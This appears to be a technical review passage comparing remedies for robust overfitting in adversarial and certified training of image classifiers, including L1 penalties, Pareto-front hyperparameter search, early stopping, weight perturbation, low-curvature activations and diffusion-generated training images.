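| Ordinary adversarial training (Dong, Xu and colleagues) | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (Yu and colleagues) | 47.7 | 55.6 |

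The L1 penalty seems to have lowered the final robust error by about 2 points and raised the best robust error by about as much. So it helped somewhat if training ran to the end, but stopping at the best checkpoint would have produced a more robust network without it. The penalised network made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, though, with a natural error of 15.4% at its best checkpoint, compared with 18.2% for an unpenalised network stopped using a validation set.

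If the 55.2% figure for L2 is right, tuning the coefficient achieved practically nothing by the end of training. If the 51.4% figure is right, tuning removed about half of the decline.

The sweep included no λ between 5 × 10⁻⁵, where the L1-penalised network still overfitted, and 5 × 10⁻⁴, where the training and validation curves matched. An intermediate value might have narrowed the gap with less damage. The sweep also covered only one architecture, trained adversarially. Still, it shows that the curves can match because the network has become worse, so one needs to check how high they are as well as how close together.

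### What speaks for the matching rule

Mao and colleagues didn't raise the penalty that far. The largest λ they chose was 5 × 10⁻⁵, the value that did best in Rice and colleagues' sweep, and for certified training on CIFAR-10 they never went above 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also required training and validation performance to match only roughly. In the invented example, someone who accepted a 10-point gap would have stopped at 50% validation accuracy, only 3 points below the best result.

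The comparison of λ values is less reassuring because the two groups used different optimisers. Rice and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which the penalty shrinks a weight by the learning rate times λ at each update. At their initial learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.01 that had no other effect on the loss would take about 2,000 updates to reach zero, or fewer with momentum. With Adam, it would take about 20, as estimated earlier, so a λ that is mild in one training setup may be strong in another.

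A more serious defence is that fully certifying a single network can take days, so Mao and colleagues had good reason to look for a signal that is faster to compute. But this doesn't justify using the gap, because calculating it already requires measuring performance on the validation images. One could simply choose the λ with the highest validation performance, with no extra computation.

The gap would be the better signal only if maximising the measures that take little compute were misleading, which is plausible in certified training. Choosing the highest natural accuracy favours weakly constrained networks, and a verifier can't prove many of their correct answers. Choosing the highest certified accuracy from interval bounds favours networks that are constrained more strongly than a complete verifier needs.

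A small gap in natural accuracy doesn't necessarily predict high certified accuracy any better, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does. A test would need to measure the gap and the fully certified accuracy at several values of λ.

### A search that ignores the gap

Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that comparing certified training methods at one setting each is misleading, because every method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy. They look instead for the Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other.

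One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both natural and certified accuracy and better in at least one. The Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network dominates. Three networks from the SABR front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show the kind of choice it offers:

| Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | λ (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 83.10 | 60.03 | 1.4 |
| 81.96 | 64.11 | 4.8 |
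| 79.90 | 64.49 | 4.4 |

Moving from the first network to the second lowers natural accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1, a trade most users would accept. Moving from the second to the third lowers natural accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. A search for the highest certified accuracy alone would end at the third network.

Kaulen and colleagues tune λ together with all the other settings. For each method and benchmark, the search works as follows:

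1. Train ten networks with random settings. λ can take any value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴.
2. Measure natural accuracy, and estimate certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers. The slower of these run only on images that the faster ones can't certify.
3. Fit two statistical models, called Gaussian processes, that predict the two accuracies from the settings and also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
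4. Use the predictions to find the settings likely to improve the front most, train a network with them and update the models.
5. Stop after 100 networks. Run the whole search with three random seeds and combine the results.
6. Run a complete verifier on the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If there are more than five, group those with nearly identical results and verify one from each group.

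The search uses area to measure how much a new network would improve the front in step 4. A network with 80% natural accuracy and 60% certified accuracy covers a rectangle with an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Another network adds to the total only if part of its rectangle lies outside the area already covered. The search also sets minimum accuracies, such as 60% natural and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid spending time on networks that do well on only one of the two.

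The budget of 300 networks per method and benchmark is similar to that of Mao and colleagues' grid search. Half of that was often enough for a good approximation, but for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the covered area grew by another 4% between the 50th and the 100th network of each run.

The next table compares each of Mao and colleagues' results with a comparable or better network that Kaulen and colleagues picked from these fronts. Each cell gives natural and then certified accuracy in percent, with Mao and colleagues' result before the arrow.

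| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 → 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 → 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 → 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 → 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 → 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 → 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 → 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 → 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 → 42.10 / 27.42 |
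| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 → 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 → 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 → 39.75 / 30.67 |

The new network dominates the old one in all but two of the twelve cases, SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. Some improvements in certified accuracy are too small to matter, but on TinyImageNet SABR gains 11.5 points of natural accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues got similar accuracies when they retrained settings from earlier papers in their own program, so the software doesn't seem to explain the gains. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, though, part of the gain may come from using a slower version of the method than Mao and colleagues did. They chose that version because it generally performed better.

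So better networks existed than those the benchmark found with its grid search and matching rule. This doesn't show that the matching rule caused the shortfall, because the new search also varied many settings that Mao and colleagues had fixed or limited to a few values.

### Similar penalties without the matching rule

The rule can be checked indirectly against the values of λ on the new fronts. Kaulen and colleagues list up to three networks per front, one from each end and one from the middle. In the table, Mao and colleagues' λ comes before the arrow and the range across the listed networks comes after it, both in units of 10⁻⁶.

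| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 → 0.03–0.87 | 0 → 0.09–0.20 | 10 → 1.3–5.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 → 0.07–2.4 | 0 → 0.08–0.34 | 10 → 0.04–5.8 |
| SABR | 1 → 1.4–4.8 | 0 → 0.08–0.66 | 10 → 6.0–12 |
| MTL-IBP | 3 → 1.1–1.4 | 0 → 0.14–0.36 | 50 → 7.2–7.3 |

In both studies, the penalties are generally largest on TinyImageNet and very small on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the new search couldn't return exactly zero because its range started at 10⁻⁸. Since the search used only accuracy to select penalties, this broad agreement is the best evidence that the matching rule gives penalties of roughly the right order of magnitude.

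But the new λ is smaller than the benchmark's in 18 of the 23 listed networks, excluding the 8/255 column, where Mao and colleagues used no penalty. We would expect this if matching tends to set λ too high. The clearest case is MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, where λ is about a seventh of Mao and colleagues' value and both accuracies are about 3 to 4 points higher. For SABR at 2/255, however, the new λ is larger in all three networks.

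Other differences make the comparison rough. Kaulen and colleagues trained on batches of 512 images, whereas earlier work on these datasets usually used 128, and let the search choose between three optimisers. All three listed IBP networks for 8/255 use AdamW, which by default applies weight decay, so both this and the L1 penalty were shrinking their weights.

λ also varies a great deal within some fronts. Among the IBP networks at 2/255, the largest value is about 35 times the smallest. At values this low, the penalty may have so little effect that the search had no reason to prefer one over another.

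A direct check would be to measure whether the best networks have a gap. Kaulen and colleagues report accuracy only on the evaluation images, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) have released 145 networks from the final fronts in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. Measuring these networks' natural and adversarial accuracy on the training images would take little compute and would show how large a gap a well-tuned certified network typically has. If many of them have gaps of 10 points or more, a close match is the wrong target for a search.

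### Settings that mattered more

Kaulen and colleagues also used a method called fANOVA to estimate how much each setting mattered. It fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings, then calculates how much of the variation in the predictions each setting accounts for. α gets a high score if changing it across its range moves the predicted accuracy a lot, whatever the other settings are.

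Their discussion of the results never names the L1 weight among the influential settings. It names these instead:

- For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight of the natural loss, and how that weight changes during the warm-up.
- For SABR, the size of the propagated box, τ, and the strength of the attack.
- For MTL-IBP, the weight of the IBP loss, α.
- For several methods, training at a larger perturbation radius than the one used for evaluation.

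The length of the warm-up also mattered, as did the number of ordinary training epochs before it.

The IBP front at 2/255 shows roughly how strong these effects are. Kaulen and colleagues define the final weight of the natural loss as a fraction of its starting weight. If their listed values follow that definition, the three networks ended training with natural-loss weights of about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18. Their natural accuracies were 75.26%, 71.40% and 69.18%, and their certified accuracies were 54.29%, 55.54% and 55.99%. Natural accuracy varied by about 6 points, while certified accuracy varied by less than 2. Mao and colleagues never tried a natural-loss weight above 0.3, so their grid excluded settings like those of the first two networks.

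A low or absent importance score for λ suggests that someone with a limited budget should tune other settings first and choose λ from a few small values. λ may still have an effect, because the score depends on the range searched, and a setting with a narrow range of good values can look unimportant next to one that changes the balance between two losses.

Tuning one setting at a time can also miss good combinations. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings, which experts had already tuned, and varied only α over 20 values from 10⁻⁶ to 1. When the networks were evaluated with a fast verifier, their joint search was competitive with the resulting front, and at 2/255 it found some better networks. Adjusting only λ until the gap closes could have the same problem. For example, a large gap might mean that α is too small, in which case raising λ would address the gap less effectively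 and leave α too small.

### Tuning on the test images

Another problem with the matching rule is that Mao and colleagues' "validation" images appear to be the standard test images. Kaulen and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of the "seemingly common practice" of tuning settings on the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". But they did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. Both sets of accuracies in the comparison above therefore come from settings tuned on the test set.

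Using the gap to choose λ doesn't avoid the bias, because a network that scores well on the validation images by chance also has a smaller gap.

To find out how much tuning on the test set inflates results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a random 20% of the training images held out for validation. They tuned all the settings on those images and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts from test-set tuning dominated the new ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated" performance.

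But the experiment seems to have changed the amount of training data as well as the data used for tuning. Setting aside 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 40,000, and Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining on the full set after choosing the settings. If they didn't retrain, the networks tuned on held-out data learned from a fifth fewer images and would have been worse even if tuning on the test set caused no bias.

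The loss of data could matter quite a lot. Prach and Lampert found that Lipschitz-bounded networks gain about 5 points of certified accuracy per doubling of the data. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 images is about a third of a doubling, which would add about 1.6 points at that rate. IBP-based networks may well respond differently, so this is only a rough estimate.

The bias from choosing on the test set can be estimated too. Suppose that 100 networks have the same true certified accuracy, and that for any two of them, exactly one is certified on 10% of the images. On 10,000 test images, the difference between two such networks' scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The highest score among the 100 would then be about 0.6 points above the true accuracy. Real searches include many networks that are too weak to score highest, which would make the bias smaller.

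On these rough figures, the smaller training set could account for more of the drop than tuning on the test set. That wouldn't excuse tuning on the test set, but it makes the word "substantially" hard to justify from this experiment alone. To separate the two effects, both searches could use the same 40,000 training images, with one tuned on the held-out images and the other on the test images.

Tuning the regularisation strength λ until training and validation performance match requires held-out images, and taking them from the training set leaves less data for a network that may be overfitting because it has too little. A smaller validation set reduces that loss but makes the gap harder to measure. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the standard error roughly triples, to about 1.5 points. One solution is to choose λ with the validation set and then retrain with the same λ on all the training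 images, including the held-out ones. This assumes that the best value changes little when the dataset grows by a few per cent or even a quarter.

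## How do other remedies for overfitting compare with an L1 penalty?

In adversarial training, several remedies produce more robust networks than an L1 penalty does. Early stopping takes the least compute, and training on large numbers of generated images has the biggest effect. There is much less evidence about certified training, where researchers have tried only some of these remedies.

### Early stopping

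Early stopping uses validation images to choose a checkpoint rather than a penalty. It measures adversarial accuracy on these images after each epoch and keeps the network from the epoch with the highest accuracy. This takes a single training run, which can end soon after the accuracy starts to fall.

Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to decide when to stop training an 18-layer ResNet. Early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint and 53.0% at the end of training with an L1 penalty.

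The early-stopped network withstood the attack on about six more test images in every 100 than the L1-penalised network did at the end of training, but it did worse on unaltered images, with a natural error of 18.2% against 15.9%. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found a similar difference in natural accuracy, which was 81.6% for their early-stopped ResNet and 83.7% when they trained it to the end.

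### Cutout, mixup and pseudo-labelled images

Rice and colleagues tested three other remedies on the same kind of network, at radius 8/255. For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint chosen using the validation images.

| Remedy | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, final (%) | Natural error, best checkpoint (%) | Natural error, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
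| L1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Pseudo-labelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |

Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, so the network can't always rely on the same details. The best square was 14 pixels wide, which covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image. Wider squares reduced robust overfitting, but no width eliminated it. Cutout combined with early stopping performed only as well as early stopping alone.

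Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Robust test error fell fairly steadily during training, though with a lot of noise, so mixup reduced robust overfitting. But it led to the highest final natural error in the table.

The last remedy added 500,000 photographs from the TinyImages collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. Each training batch was half CIFAR-10 and half these pseudo-labelled images, which doubled the computation per epoch. This was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, with a robust error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

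The final figure of 47.1% understates how useful the extra images were. Robust test error fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points rather than climbing steadily. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about half a point, so the network must have been changing from epoch to epoch. Choosing a good checkpoint was therefore still important, even without severe robust overfitting.

All the alternatives ended with a lower robust error than the L1 penalty. The penalty's advantage was its low natural error, but cutout came within a point of that and ended 4.2 points lower in robust error.

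### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of those seen in training. After each update,

average ← 0.995 × average + 0.005 × current weights

Averaging a network's weights over training smooths out the jumps between updates, and the averaged network is then tested in place of the current one. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) list this among their standard settings in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. But when they trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 alone for 400 epochs, its adversarial accuracy fell from 55.2% to 46.2%.

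That isn't surprising, because this kind of average mostly reflects the last 200 updates, and the decline lasted about 300 epochs. At their batch size, 200 updates span about eight epochs if they update the average after every batch. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight averaging did improve robustness when combined with data augmentation.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. An overfitted network tends to have a low training loss at its exact weights but a much higher one nearby. AWP trains the network to keep the loss low in the neighbourhood too. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes the following steps for each batch:

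1. Run PGD on the images.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on the attacked images. In each layer the shift can be at most a small share of the size of the weights, such as 0.5%.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and use that gradient to update the original weights.

This adds about 8% to training time. The limit in step 2 is relative because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged.

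The paper compares AWP with other remedies on an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. These are averages over five runs, with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Adversarial accuracy, best (%) | Adversarial accuracy, final (%) | Natural accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Natural accuracy, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 | 84.56 |
| With L1 penalty | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 | 83.42 |
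| With L2 penalty | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 | 81.97 |
| With cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 | 83.46 |
| With mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 | 78.50 |
| With AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 | 81.11 |

AWP removed nearly all of the decline and raised the best accuracy by 2.6 points, which early stopping can't do. The L1 penalty raised final accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the best by 0.8. These two figures estimate the penalty's effect better than a comparison across separate studies would, because the network without a penalty comes from the same experiment.

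But a stronger L1 penalty might have reduced the decline further. The paper gives λ as 5 × 10⁻⁶ and describes this as the best value from Rice and colleagues, whose best value was ten times larger. But the paper's figure may be a misprint.

The natural accuracies are also puzzling. The unpenalised network reaches 85.6% at its best checkpoint, whereas Rice and colleagues and Singla and colleagues both found about 82% for early-stopped networks of this size. Early stopping beats the L1 penalty on unaltered images too if we use the paper's figures, but does worse if we use those from Rice and colleagues.

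Making AWP stronger kept narrowing the generalisation gap, but past a certain point it lowered adversarial accuracy on both training and test images. The gap was smallest with a limit of 2%, at which AWP was too strong. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same problem with large shifts and suggests that the network then uses too much of its capacity to resist changes to its weights.

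AWP also helped less when the network had extra data. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES on a Wide ResNet, but only from 59.53% to 60.05% for a method that trained on additional unlabelled images.

### Low-curvature activations

Singla and colleagues changed the network's activation function, which is ReLU in most of the networks above. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, whereas SiLU, which multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), bends gradually. They measured how sharply a smooth function bends by the maximum of its second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU.

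Their theoretical argument concerns a two-layer classifier. Suppose its output is c away from changing the predicted class, its gradient has length g, and its output curves by at most ν in any direction. If a quadratic approximation holds, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is tiny but only 0.5 when ν is 4. Activation functions that bend less sharply tend to reduce ν, so an attacker may need a larger change. But this argument concerns robustness on a given image and doesn't explain why the generalisation gap should shrink.

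In experiments the gap did shrink, and dramatically. Singla and colleagues used a function that multiplies x by sigmoid(βx), so that a larger β means a sharper bend. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy at the end of training:

| β | Adversarial accuracy, training (%) | Adversarial accuracy, test (%) | Gap (points) | Natural accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.00 | 45.24 | 1.76 | 73.57 |
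| 1 (SiLU) | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.24 | 80.55 |
| 2 | 69.65 | 49.60 | 20.05 | 83.39 |
| 4 | 83.00 | 49.92 | 33.08 | 84.48 |
| 10 | 89.20 | 50.63 | 38.57 | 83.57 |

The network with the smallest gap did worst on test images, both with and without an attack. Choosing β by how closely training and validation performance match would lead to β = 0.5, where adversarial accuracy is more than 5 points lower than at β = 10.

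With SiLU, adversarial accuracy fell by only 0.5 points from the chosen checkpoint to the end of training, compared with 1.8 for ReLU. But ReLU still ended slightly higher, at 49.25%. On CIFAR-100, where ReLU lost 7.1 points, SiLU ended higher, at 24.3% compared with 18.8%. Smoothness wasn't essential, because leaky ReLU also narrowed the gap, and it has a corner, though a gentler one than ReLU's.

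The benefit of a low-curvature activation such as SiLU seems to depend on the size of the network. Singla and colleagues found that very wide networks did about equally well with ReLU and SiLU. The Wide ResNet that lost 9 points in the experiment by Wang and colleagues used both SiLU and weight averaging, so the two together were not enough to prevent robust overfitting there.

### Generated images

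Training on generated images does more to reduce overfitting. Wang and colleagues generated extra training images with EDM, an existing diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. To get a million images, they generated five million and kept the fifth in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. As in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments, each epoch still contained only 50,000 images.

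They then varied the number of generated images while training a Wide ResNet for 400 epochs with TRADES. The attack is 40-step PGD at radius 8/255.

| Generated images | Adversarial accuracy, best (%) | Adversarial accuracy, final (%) | Natural accuracy, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.66 | 46.47 | 82.59 |
| 50,000 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 85.47 |
| 100,000 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 87.47 |
| 200,000 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 89.48 |
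| 500,000 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 90.58 |
| 1 million | 64.67 | 64.50 | 90.89 |
| 50 million | 65.35 | 65.23 | 91.15 |

Robust overfitting practically disappears with about 500,000 images or more. With a million images, final adversarial accuracy rises by about 18 points, compared with 4 points from an L1 penalty on the smaller ResNet. Natural accuracy also rises, so this remedy avoids the trade-off that most others involve.

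The generalisation gap also narrowed, partly because training accuracy fell as the number of images grew. Unlike with a strong penalty, accuracy on new images rose at the same time.

With enough data, the network is more likely to underfit. Using 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400, with no decline in between. A larger network trained on 50 million images reached 70.7%. With a million generated images, Cutout no longer helped, giving 63.30% AutoAttack accuracy against 63.35% for ordinary crops and flips. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with an L1 penalty, but it too may have little overfitting left to correct.

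The generated images have to be good, though. When Wang and colleagues cut the generator from 20 steps to 5, which made its images much less realistic, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 63.4% to 57.8%.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They build on it by rewarding the classifier when its representation of an attacked image is similar to the diffusion model's internal representation of the original. This consistently improved both natural and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, compared with using generated images alone.

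Adding a modest number of generated images may leave a substantial gap. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 50,000 generated images had a gap of 14.32 points in adversarial accuracy under an earlier method, UIAT. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 2.51 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy on new images from 30.98% to 36.20%.

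More data also seems to help only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who found that robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the network and the dataset but projected that it would level off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images would fool people too. Their best network reached 73.7% against AutoAttack.

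### Certified-training losses against catastrophic overfitting

De Palma and Durand used losses from certified training to prevent catastrophic overfitting when training on one-step attacks. If the loss curves sharply inside the box of allowed perturbations, the network can learn to have a low loss where the attack lands and a high loss elsewhere. The interval bound propagation (IBP) loss makes this harder because it bounds the loss over the whole box.

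Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

Exp-IBP loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

This matters in deep networks, where the IBP loss can be enormous at the start of training. If the attack loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is about a billion, but the Exp-IBP loss is only 10.

De Palma and Durand trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs. At radius 8/255, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks collapsed about halfway through, and at 24/255 it was zero by the third epoch. Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

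A longer experiment on the seven-layer network common in certified training used N-FGSM, a one-step attack with added noise. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM alone ended with 0.2% AutoAttack accuracy. Exp-IBP raised this to 14.8%, close to the 15.1% from ten-step PGD, and plain IBP did best at 16.7%. On CIFAR-100, however, ten-step PGD reached 6.2%, while Exp-IBP and plain IBP both stayed below 4%. On SVHN, adding MTL-IBP to N-FGSM caused a collapse at 12/255.

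The study also includes a rare direct test of what an L1 penalty does to interval bounds. De Palma and Durand designed a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, which starts with the width of the input box and multiplies it through the absolute weights of every layer, ignoring the ReLUs. For a network with one weight in each of two layers, this is

2ε × |w₁| × |w₂|

For two weights in sequence, ForwAbs stays the same if one grows tenfold and the other shrinks tenfold, whereas an L1 penalty changes. ForwAbs lowered the IBP loss about as much as MTL-IBP did. An L1 penalty could not match this reduction even with λ = 0.04, which is 800 times the largest value in the grid used by Mao and colleagues. This result comes from a single setting, a ResNet at 8/255, but it is evidence against an L1 penalty being an efficient way to narrow interval bounds.

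These results don't show that certified-training losses reduce robust overfitting, because De Palma and Durand were trying to prevent the collapse and ran most of their experiments for only 30 epochs.

### What carries over to certified training?

Apart from the L1 penalty, the remedies with the best evidence in certified training are dropout and generated images, which Altstidl and colleagues tested in Lipschitz-bounded networks. Early stopping had little benefit for those networks because their certified accuracy hardly fell during training. It would also be awkward to use with SABR or MTL-IBP, because complete verification is far too slow to run after every epoch. Mao and colleagues used weight averaging with MTL-IBP but didn't measure its effect separately.

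The results for cutout, mixup, pseudo-labelled images, AWP and low-curvature activations all come from adversarial training. Some of these methods would be easy to try with IBP. For example, AWP could shift the weights to raise the IBP loss instead of the attack loss. AWP would make most sense at small radii, since a network that already underfits at 8/255 would gain little from more regularisation.

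SiLU would need more work because it falls and then rises as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval doesn't always give correct bounds. Leaky ReLU with a positive slope avoids this problem, and a branch-and-bound verifier can split it into its two straight pieces, as it does an ordinary ReLU.
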